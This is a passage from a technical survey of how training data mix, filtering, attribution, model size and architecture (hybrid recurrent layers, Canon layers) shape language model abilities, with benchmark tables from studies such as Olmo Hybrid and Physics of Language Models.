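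The other scores barely changed, except on LAMBADA. The seven-point gain there with the weak filter probably did not come from removing biology text, because LAMBADA is very sensitive to mid-training, which lowered even the unfiltered model's score from 63% to 47%.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers they had filtered out. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work, all the models improved, but the filtered ones still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline. Those tokens amount to about 0.06% of the original training text, so a larger collection might have closed the gap.

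Putting the facts in the prompt worked much better. When the question came with a paper's abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts but left most of the models' ability to read about biology and use what they read. Gaps in a model's training data therefore matter less than closed-book exam results would suggest if the user can provide the relevant documents.

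Filtering seems to work less well on general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. Models trained without harmful text are not consistently harder to turn towards harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on abilities that require precise knowledge, which being rude does not. A specific fact about a virus appears in only a few documents, and a model can't easily work it out from other text. If they are right, removing a domain's text should reduce accuracy most in domains that depend on specialised facts.

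### Training only on old text

A more drastic experiment replaces the whole corpus. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same architecture and training compute.

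Talkie did about as well as its twin on language understanding and numeracy but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in average performance between the two. Talkie also predicted descriptions of historical events less well, measured in bits per byte, when the events came after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s.

In programming, models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than modern models. Levine and colleagues compared pairs of the two at several sizes, giving each model a few example Python programs and 100 attempts at each problem. The old-text models' correct solutions were all either single lines or small changes to the examples. One model turned a function that encodes a cipher into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. The old-text models got better at programming as they got larger, but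 slowly.

Differences in subject matter don't explain the whole gap in knowledge. All of talkie's text comes from scans, and scanning errors make it harder to learn from. In separate experiments, models trained on scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, or 70% after simple cleaning. The modern twin's web training data may also have included some of the test questions. But some later text got into talkie's corpus, and the model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany from it. This would make the gap smaller. The programming result is harder to attribute to these factors, because Python did not exist in 1930.

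### Tracing a skill back to documents

Filtering starts with a guess about which text matters. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds tokens about medicine, and that these may not be exactly the tokens that make a model better at medicine. Training-data attribution instead starts from a model's performance on test questions and estimates which documents contributed to it.

The usual method compares gradients. A text's gradient is a list, with one number for each parameter, of how the loss on that text would change if the parameter increased slightly. Training on a document moves the parameters a small step, of size η, in the direction opposite to the document's gradient g_d. If g_q is the gradient for a test question and its correct answer, then:

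change in the question's loss ≈ −η × (g_d · g_q)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a hypothetical network with two parameters, a document with gradient (2, 1) and a question with gradient (3, −1) give 6 − 1 = 5. The result is positive, so training on the document lowers the loss on the question. A document with gradient (−2, 1) gives −6 − 1 = −7, so training on it would raise the loss.

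Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, applied a version of this method to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. It compresses the gradients so that comparing millions of documents is feasible. Scores for single documents are too noisy to trust, so Matlin and colleagues averaged them over groups. They used the 24 topics and 24 formats that Wettig and colleagues devised for web pages, which make 576 bins, such as questions and answers about social life. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.68 million in all, and scored them on four tests:

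- SocialIQA, on people's feelings and motives in everyday situations
- the social science questions in MMLU
- the science, technology and mathematics (STEM) questions in MMLU
- ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions

SocialIQA's correlation with each of the other three tests across the 576 bins was at most 0.22, while those three had correlations of at least 0.53 with one another. Literature, social life, customer support pages and question-and-answer forums helped on SocialIQA. Technical documentation and academic writing helped most on the other tests, including MMLU's social science questions. A developer who wanted better results on those questions might gain more from technical documentation than from conversations about people, although the study didn't test this by retraining a model.

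Oddly, customer support pages about literature scored highest for SocialIQA, at 16 standard deviations above the average bin. Each score is an average per document, so a rare kind of page can rank first while contributing little to the model overall. The categories were designed for web pages, so the bins also leave out the corpus's dedicated code, mathematics, arXiv and Wikipedia collections, which is a serious gap in any account of where STEM skill comes from.

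### Why the method needs an open corpus, and how far the check goes

Researchers can't calculate a document's gradient without the document, and the score means little unless the model trained on it, as Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) explains. Many models that developers call open come with their parameters but not their training data. A substitute corpus might differ from the real one in the places that matter. Outsiders therefore can't run this analysis on most commercial models, whose training data is undisclosed.

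Even with the right corpus, a gradient score only estimates a document's influence. It approximates how one more small training step on the document would change the finished model, which may differ from the document's effect earlier in training. Matlin and colleagues also took the document gradients from the base model and the question gradients from its instruction-tuned version, which adds another approximation.

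The best check would be to retrain Olmo 3 without the high-scoring documents, but this would be very expensive. Matlin and colleagues instead used unlearning, a short extra round of training that tries to make a finished model forget chosen documents while keeping its other abilities. For each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones from the same topic.

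Forgetting the influential documents did clearly more damage on SocialIQA than forgetting random ones. The evidence was weak on MMLU's STEM questions, where one statistical test found a difference and another did not. Social science showed no significant difference, and on ARC-Challenge the influential documents tended to do slightly less damage than the random ones. The check therefore supports the scores for one of the four sets of questions. Even for SocialIQA, it mainly shows that the method can pick out important documents within a topic, which is a narrower claim than saying that literature matters more than software manuals to social reasoning.

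The failures on the other tests don't prove that the scores are wrong, because unlearning is an imperfect substitute for removal. If hundreds of other documents contain the same fact, making a model forget a few of them may change little. Ai2 describes experiments in which Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach tested unlearning on an earlier Olmo model. They found that facts were harder to erase the more often they appeared in the pretraining data, and that whether unlearning seemed to have worked could depend on how researchers measured it. Filtering before training avoids this problem because the model never learns from the removed text, but every new question about the data requires training another model.

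## When does model size matter more than the mix?

A model that is too small can learn almost nothing from a domain's text, even when that text is in its training data. When a model lacks the capacity to learn all its domains fully, rarely mentioned facts are the first things it fails to learn. Size therefore matters more than the mix for rare facts, but it matters less for skills that rely on a few widely used patterns, such as much of programming. Across whole domains, small specialist models and large general ones are more closely matched, and most published comparisons change several things at once.

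### How much a model can store

In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a transformer can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a birthday takes about 8.5 bits because it is one of 365 days. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes.

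That figure applies to facts that a model has been trained on about 1,000 times each. At 100 exposures, it falls to about 1 bit per parameter (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*). What a model stores therefore depends on the mix as well as on size, because a domain's share of the training data affects how often its facts appear.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) reported a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can beat chance on them only by memorising them. They kept enlarging the dataset until the total amount memorised stopped rising. Memorising random strings is a different task from learning facts from sentences, so this figure doesn't simply replace the older one.

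The limit is tight on either estimate. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth as much, which is too little to hold all the text even in compressed form.

Basareh and colleagues dispute that capacity grows in proportion to size. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could perfectly memorise a given number of random facts within 40,000 passes over them. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But this measure leaves out the embedding table, which had a row for every person, place or relation in the data and so grew with the dataset. Training adjusts that table too, so it may hold some of the information. These networks are also tiny, and it isn't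 clear what the result implies for a model with billions of parameters and a fixed vocabulary.

Reasoning over facts seems to take far more parameters than storing them. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a model can reliably reason over 0.008 bits of information per parameter, or one bit for about every 124 parameters. Storage capacity is about 250 times higher, at roughly 2 bits per parameter, but the two figures measure information in different ways, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

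### Why a small model skips rare facts

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models only on biographies. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when biographies are only part of the training text. They invented people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and stated these facts in varied sentences. They then trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mix of these biographies and web text. They counted a fact as learned if the model could complete a sentence about it exactly.

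With 320,000 biographies in the training data, 70-million-parameter models stayed near zero accuracy as the biographies' share rose from 10% to 25% of the mix. Accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens, when each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter with a third as many exposures, so a lack of repetition doesn't explain the low accuracy.

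Larger models had thresholds too. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy stayed near zero until biographies made up more than 30% of the training mix, and reached about 80% when they made up 40%. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and also in a simple mathematical skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points.

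Like Dai and Zheng, they explain this by competition for capacity. They compare training to packing a knapsack, with the model storing whatever lowers the total loss most for the room it takes up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each bit of capacity used for biographies lowers the loss by 1 unit. The first bits used for web text, which store things like grammar and common words, lower it by 100 units each, and later bits lower it by less and less. If a small model runs out of room while another bit of web text would still lower the loss by 5 units, it stores no biographies. A larger model reaches the point where another bit of web text would lower the loss by less than 1 unit, and it uses its remaining capacity for biographies. The switch is sudden because every biography lowers the loss by the same amount per bit.

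The argument can be put in symbols. Let M be the model's capacity, r the biographies' share of the mix and p how often any one fact comes up within them. If the loss on web text is C + A × M^(−α), then one more unit of capacity is worth:

- r × p when it goes to biographies
- (1 − r) × A × α × M^(−α−1) when it goes to web text

Setting the two equal gives the threshold. For small shares it is approximately:

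r_threshold ∝ 1 / (p × M^(α+1))

A larger model can therefore learn from a smaller share of the training data, and the minimum share it needs falls faster than size rises. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies that appeared at very different frequencies. The minimum frequency at which a model learned a fact was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on how quickly the loss on web text fell with size. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large learns facts that are about 14 times as rare.

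The rule fits their first experiments less well. By this formula, the 410-million-parameter model should have needed only about half the share that the 70-million-parameter model did, even with four times as many biographies to learn, but it needed more. One possible reason is that the theory assumes fully trained models, and at a given share each biography appeared only a quarter as often in the larger model's training.

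Facts in a real domain vary widely in frequency, so they have different thresholds. As the domain's share rises, a few more facts reach their thresholds at each step, and the average loss falls smoothly. This is probably why the data mixing laws' smooth curves fit so well even though learning any one fact can be close to all-or-nothing.

The theory also implies that removing some facts from the training data can help a model learn more facts overall. Gu and colleagues tested this on a 410-million-parameter model that was learning almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When they kept only 56% of the biographies, without changing the biographies' total share of the training data, each one appeared more often and accuracy rose to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero. Adding very short versions of the facts is less wasteful, and it also makes each fact appear more often for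 the same number of tokens. On real Wikipedia biographies, this method let a model learn up to 20 times as many facts.

### What small trial runs miss

Thresholds can make small trial runs misleading. In a trial with a 70-million-parameter model, raising the biographies' share from 10% to 25% would appear only to make the model worse at predicting web pages, so a sensible developer would cut the biographies. But at each share Gu and colleagues tried between 10% and 40%, accuracy jumped past 60% once the model passed a certain size, which was never more than 410 million parameters.

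The jump shows up in the loss as well, so measuring loss instead of accuracy doesn't solve the problem. A mix that is right for a small model can also be wrong for a large one. If the small model can't store a set of rare facts, it does better when their share of the mix goes to other text. The risk is greatest for sources made up of many separate facts, such as drug interactions or case citations, and smaller for broad subjects whose main ideas come up constantly.

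### Facts favour parameters, code favours text

A budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, by the 6ND estimate. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the best split of compute between parameters and tokens depends on the skill. It used budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations and models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured the loss on correct answers to knowledge questions and on code.

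The best split between model size and amount of training text depended on the skill. The usual recipe picks the split with the lowest loss on general text. Compared with that split, larger models trained on less text did better on knowledge questions, while smaller models trained on more text did better on code.

The mix could have caused this difference, since it was 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code. Roberts and colleagues therefore trained more models at the smallest compute budget, varying the knowledge share from 22% to 85% in one set and the code share from 11% to over 80% in another. As a skill's share rose, the best model size for that skill increased. But at equal shares of relevant text, the best model for knowledge was still larger than the best model for code, and its size rose faster as the share increased. They attribute this to code being easier to compress. Programming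 conventions recur across files, whereas each capital city or date of birth has to be stored separately.

The best model size also depends on the text a developer uses to judge the models. At the smallest budget, judging by web pages instead of code changed the estimated best size by nearly 50% for some mixes and by over 30% for the standard mix. At the three largest budgets, the difference was smaller but still above 10%.

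Roberts and colleagues varied the mix only at their smallest compute budget, and even their largest budget was about 1/350 of the compute used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3. If the pattern holds at full scale, the common practice of training small models on enormous amounts of text should help them more with code than with knowledge. The smaller Olmo 3, for example, was trained on about 850 tokens per parameter.

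### Rare facts in released models

Observations of released models support the same conclusion. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mentioned the relevant person, place or thing. Larger models also did better on rare facts. More recently, researchers have measured the two effects together and questioned how to interpret them.

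In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then used an automated service to check whether the references were real. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

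P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for the unknown amount of training text. The function σ turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.48 to the sum, and getting the same increase from S would take about 1,600 times as many works. A topic with more works also has more references to memorize, so this doesn't mean that a document must appear 1,600 times as often.

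Size alone explained 42% of the variation in quality, and topic coverage explained another 18%. Much of the rest may come from training, since models with the same number of parameters differed in quality by up to 0.23. The study is observational, and Smith and colleagues point out that larger models tend to be trained on better data.

Even a very large model can score poorly on an obscure topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters in total, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has only 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate from their formula that raising the second score to 0.90 would take around 50 trillion parameters. That figure is far outside the range of the fit, but it suggests that adding parameters is an inefficient way to improve accuracy on obscure subjects.

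Li (2026) reports an even closer link with size in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a set of 1,400 factual questions ranging from well known to very obscure. Across 93 models whose sizes are public, the number of parameters explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. That figure is probably slightly too high, because Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

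Newer models usually beat older ones of the same size on general benchmarks, but on Li's questions they gained only about 0.13 percentage points a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers changed their data a great deal over the same period, so better mixes don't seem to have increased the number of obscure facts small models hold overall. They could still have changed which facts the models hold. A mix with more medicine might add medical facts at the expense of others, and an average over many subjects wouldn't show that change.

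In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) challenge researchers' usual view that a model gets rare facts wrong because it never stored them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave models the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it there, with or without a direct question at the end. They then asked about the same fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions, such as asking for the band given the venue and the venue given the band.

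GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly, and 11% to 12% when allowed to reason first. Rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but it directly recalled 63% of the rare facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones.

The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions, since a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded once in context, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. Wikipedia facts are also relatively prominent, so the result may not extend to the obscure researchers and institutions in Li's questions. Storage is still a serious limit for smaller models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

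### Specialist models against larger general ones

If capacity is limited, a small model that devotes most of its capacity to one domain might match a much larger general model in that domain. Bloomberg, the financial data company, made a well-known attempt at this with BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 569 billion tokens (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023). Financial text, such as news, company filings and selected web pages, made up 51% of the corpus.

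A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared its published scores with those of OpenAI's general models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*. Their table also includes BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, two general models from before ChatGPT.

| Test | BloombergGPT (50B) | GPT-NeoX (20B) | BLOOM (176B) | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in financial news and posts | 75 | 51 | 53 | 78 | 88 |
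| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 73 | 77 | 75 | 86 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 61 | 56 | 52 | 57 |
| Questions about financial reports | 43 | 30 | 36 | 60 | 76 |

BloombergGPT beat BLOOM on all four tests with less than a third of the parameters, which is some evidence for specialising. But GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of the four, with a 33-point lead on arithmetic questions about financial reports. BloombergGPT beat GPT-4 at finding names, but GPT-NeoX, a smaller general model, did as well as BloombergGPT, so training on financial text probably doesn't explain that win.

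Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models might lead because they are larger. The comparison can't show this, because it doesn't control for size, data, compute or post-training, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4. It shows only that a newer general model overtook a specialist.

*The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, by Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), is a better-controlled study. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and trained them further on Portuguese web pages. They trained the general version of each model on one pass through 58 billion tokens of unfiltered pages, and the specialist versions on about seven passes through 8.4 billion tokens that classifiers had picked out as legal, medical or accounting text. At each size, all versions had the same starting model, architecture and compute budget,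 but the specialists saw fewer distinct documents and more repetition.

The researchers tested the models on Brazilian professional exams and scored them by the probability they gave the correct answer. The specialised models did better in their own field than the general models at every size, although the researchers had expected specialising to help large models less, because a large model has room to learn every field. As the models grew, the gap stayed roughly constant in law and seemed to widen in medicine and accounting. The 14-billion-parameter legal model also reached its best result with 4.3 times less compute than its general counterpart, compared with 1.6 times less at 1.5 billion parameters.

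The general models did better on Portuguese exams in other subjects, which suggests that the topic of the pages the classifiers picked made the difference, rather than the quality of the writing. The medical and accounting results are less certain than the legal one, because relevant pages were scarce and the researchers had to accept weaker matches. The study compares specialist and general models only at the same size, so it doesn't show whether a small specialist can beat a larger generalist.

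Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) address that question in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*. They trained three general models further on 5.1 billion words of German medical web pages and tested them on German medical questions:

| Starting model | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 |

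The two scores in each row are for models of the same size and architecture, though the second also reflects extra training. Specialising added about 6 points to the 7-billion-parameter models' scores, and closed a little under half of the gap between Qwen and the unspecialised 24-billion-parameter model. The remaining gap varied by test. On clinical knowledge, the specialised Qwen scored 76.6% and the larger model 78.9%, but on a translated set of medical exam questions they scored 52.6% and 68.8%.

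The two 7-billion-parameter models differed by 9 points before either was trained on the medical text, so the choice of starting model mattered more than that training. This difference can't be due to size. Size also can't be the only reason for the 24-billion-parameter model's lead, since its data and training were different too.

In Doll and colleagues' study, gains shrank as models got larger, unlike in the Brazilian study, but the two studies used different baselines. Malaquias Junior and colleagues compared specialist models with models given the same amount of extra training on general Portuguese text, while Doll and colleagues compared them with models given no extra training. The larger Mistral model may simply have learned more German medicine before the extra training.

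Other comparisons show smaller benefits from domain training. *EURO-5K* (2026) tested models on identifying reporting obligations in European Union law. Saul, a version of Mistral 7B with extra legal training, scored only 0.3 points higher than the original, which is within the noise. A general Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat both by 2 to 3 points, but it is only slightly larger and differs in architecture and pretraining, so its lead isn't good evidence for the effect of size. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medically fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama was worse at interpreting medical jargon than the general version. That result concerns fine-tuning, which can distort what a model has already learned, rather than the pretraining mix.

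Specialist training seems to help most when a model has to answer from memory. *MedMeta* (2026) had models write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. When the models worked from memory, language-model judges rated the answers of Google's medical model MedGemma significantly better than those of the general Gemma. When both models had source documents, neither human experts nor the language-model judges rated their answers significantly differently.

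## What does architecture change when the data stay the same?

Changing a model's architecture but not its training data usually moves benchmark averages by only a few points. The effect depends more on the skill a question requires than on its subject. One design may store more facts while another is better at finding a fact in the prompt, and a benchmark average can hide this difference.

### Attention, recurrence and experts

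In an attention layer, each token produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Because the layer keeps every key and value, a model can look up a name that appeared thousands of tokens ago. But the memory this takes grows with the length of the text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Olmo Hybrid* that one full attention layer in a model like Olmo 3 needs about half a gigabyte for a text of 32,000 tokens.

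A linear recurrent layer needs about one megabyte for a text of any length, because it keeps a single table of numbers, S, and updates it at every token. The simplest kind, gated linear attention, uses this rule:

S_new = α × S_old + v × kᵀ

Here k and v are the current token's key and value, α is a decay factor that slowly fades old entries, and v × kᵀ is a table of every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k. Gated DeltaNet first looks up the value already stored under the key, then writes only the correction. Suppose the stored value is 3 and the new value is 5. Ignoring decay, gated linear attention then stores 8, while Gated DeltaNet stores 5 if it writes at full strength.

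Each design has a theoretical weakness. A recurrent layer can't recall an arbitrary item from a list that is too long for its table. A transformer has trouble with state tracking, which means following a series of changes in order, such as tracking which cup hides a ball while someone shuffles the cups. If a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for arbitrarily long series. A hybrid, which alternates the two kinds of layer, should manage both tasks.

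Merrill and colleagues checked this with tiny four-layer networks trained on snippets of code:

| Task at its hardest setting (% correct) | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet alone | Hybrid | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow 128 changes to five variables | 23 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Recall one of 128 stored bits | 96 | 68 | 100 | 50 |
| Follow 128 swaps, then look up a bit | 54 | 64 | 100 | 50 |

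These are the best runs from a search over training settings, so they show what each design can learn, not what it usually learns.

Mixture-of-experts layers change a different part of the network, the feed-forward block that processes each token separately. They replace it with many such blocks, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts, and the layer runs the k highest-scoring ones and adds their outputs, weighted by score. With 64 experts and k = 2, the layer holds 32 times as many expert parameters as it uses on any one token. The extra parameters can store more facts without more computation per token, so they should help more on knowledge tasks than on reasoning tasks.

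### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Merrill and colleagues started from the design of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, replaced its limited-window attention layers (three in every four) with Gated DeltaNet layers, and trained the result, Olmo Hybrid, on up to 6 trillion tokens. These are the averages for each group of tests:

| Tests | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
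|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

After pretraining, the hybrid led Olmo 3 by three to four points in mathematics and multiple choice, but trailed in code and general question answering. It also trailed on one mathematics test, scoring 13.2 to Olmo 3's 15.7 on DeepMind's questions, which the developers had kept out of Olmo 3's development. After mid-training, the hybrid led in all five groups.

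Merrill and colleagues pretrained the hybrid on the improved data mix from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, not the older mix used for the 7-billion-parameter model, though they call the comparison "largely clean". They saw similar trends in a preliminary run with the older mix, but only near the start of training. The hybrid also had a smoother learning-rate schedule, 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion, and a slightly narrower network with 30 attention heads per layer instead of 32. It matched Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer tokens, but some of that reduction may come from the better mix.

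Mid-training added more differences. The researchers used a more heavily filtered version of the data and doubled the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments). They also trained two copies, each on a different set of 100 billion tokens, and merged them, following the recipe for the larger Olmo 3. The hybrid overtook Olmo 3 in code and general question answering during this stage, when the comparison is least controlled.

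The last stage extends the model to long documents. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 at 64,000 tokens. The hybrid scored 76.9 with the same extension method and 85.0 with a newer one that drops the explicit signals of token position, so more than half of its 14-point lead came from the newer method. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 was ahead by about three points.

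The final hybrid base model also scored 48.7% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 41.6% for Olmo 3. The seven-point gap reflects some combination of the architecture, the revised mix and the merged runs, and the scores alone aren't enough to separate their effects. A gap like this in medicine therefore doesn't show that a model was trained on more medical text.

### The same comparison on identical data

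In a stricter experiment, Merrill and colleagues also trained small transformers and hybrids on identical data with the same settings. At the largest size, about 1 billion parameters, the hybrid's bits per byte were lower than the transformer's by 2.9% on mathematics, 2.0% on question answering and 0.8% on code. But they matched the number and width of the layers, not the number of parameters, and the hybrid had 16% more parameters.

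To allow for size, they fitted the standard scaling law, in which B / D^β is the part of the loss that falls as the number of tokens D grows. B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer when both designs had the same exponents, a statistically clear difference. This is good evidence that hybrids learn more from each token, at least in small models. The extrapolation to 7 billion parameters is much less certain. The central estimate is that a transformer needs 1.68 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss, but the 95% interval runs from 0.91 to 3.47, which includes 1, meaning no saving.

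The results for code don't fit the theory well. Code is full of variables that change value, so a design that can track state should help most there. In percentage terms, the hybrid gained most in code only at the two smallest sizes tested, 60 million and 100 million parameters. At the two largest sizes, it gained least in code, and the 7-billion-parameter hybrid was behind in code after pretraining. The researchers also tried a version of Gated DeltaNet that is worse at state tracking because its update rule can't swap two stored values. This version failed on long sequences in the toy tasks. In the 1-billion-parameter hybrids, it did just as well as the full version, with an average of 0.667 bits per byte against 0.669.

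Merrill and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Like Dai and Zheng, they treat language as a long list of skills, but they add that a given architecture can't represent some of these compactly. A model can only approximate such a skill by memorising many cases, which takes more examples. A more capable architecture has to approximate fewer skills this way, so it learns more from the same text. This would produce a broad gain rather than one concentrated in code. The researchers acknowledge that their explanation doesn't account for why the weaker version of Gated DeltaNet did equally well.

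After post-training, the hybrid kept its lead in knowledge but lost its lead in mathematics. Once both models had trained on worked reasoning, the hybrid scored 80.5 on MMLU against Olmo 3's 74.9, but 55.2 against 57.6 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. After two further stages, which trained the models to answer without long reasoning, the hybrid still led on MMLU but scored 10.2 on the AIME against Olmo 3's 20.4. The post-training recipe had been developed for the transformer, and the hybrid's scores were also sensitive to numerical settings in the software that runs it.

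### Differences that short training runs miss

Most architecture research uses much smaller training budgets, such as 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, found that at this scale, changing only the random starting values or the order of the data could move benchmark scores by two to four points. Most differences between carefully tuned architectures were too small to distinguish from this random variation.

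In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2025), Allen-Zhu repeated the comparison with 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens from a single corpus. The models were transformers and three kinds of linear recurrent model: Mamba2 and improved versions of gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. Allen-Zhu trained each configuration two or three times at different learning rates, because a badly chosen learning rate can by itself make one design score below another.

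The main addition under test was the Canon layer, which mixes each token's internal representation, h, with those of the three tokens before it:

h′_t = h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_(t−1) + w₂h_(t−2) + w₃h_(t−3)

The model learns the weights w during training. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", and the model has to predict the next word. An attention layer can't easily match the second "Ada" to "Lovelace" unless the representation of "Lovelace" already records that "Ada" came just before it. A Canon layer copies that information directly into the representation of "Lovelace", so an attention layer doesn't have to. Canon layers add at most 0.15% to a transformer's parameters.

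Canon layers raised the transformers' average over 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. In all four combinations of model size and training length, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them. The 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers reached the plain model's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer training tokens. The gain is small compared with the differences between training corpora, but it is consistent, although the shorter runs had not shown it.

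The shorter runs used different corpora, so Allen-Zhu can't tell whether more tokens or better text made the gain visible. The transformer recipe also reduces the usual signals of token position, and these runs don't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the Canon layers.

Among the recurrent models, gated linear attention gained the most from Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet gained about half as much, and Mamba2 gained little. Gated DeltaNet beat gated linear attention at every size without Canon layers, but the two scored within 0.3 points of each other once the layers were added. Allen-Zhu concludes that, at least on standard benchmarks, much of the benefit of the more elaborate update rules comes from mixing neighbouring tokens.

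That suggests some of Olmo Hybrid's lead may come from convolution rather than recurrence. Its Gated DeltaNet layers include a short convolution that mixes four neighbouring tokens, much as a Canon layer does, and Olmo 3's attention layers have nothing similar. Convolution can't be the whole explanation, because Mamba2 layers have the same kind and a Mamba2 hybrid did worse than the transformer at 1 billion parameters. Training Olmo 3 with Canon layers would test this directly.

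### Facts in the parameters and facts in the prompt

On standard benchmarks, the recurrent models look like a cheap replacement for transformers. Allen-Zhu's results for 8-billion-parameter models include these:

| Model | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | BABILong (facts in long texts) | Birth year among 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66.9 | 60.6 | 51.3 | over 97 |
| Transformer with Canon layers | 67.7 | 62.4 | 55.3 | over 97 |
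| Gated linear attention with Canon layers | 68.0 | 63.0 | 42.2 | 66.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers | 68.2 | 64.0 | 44.8 | 68.2 |

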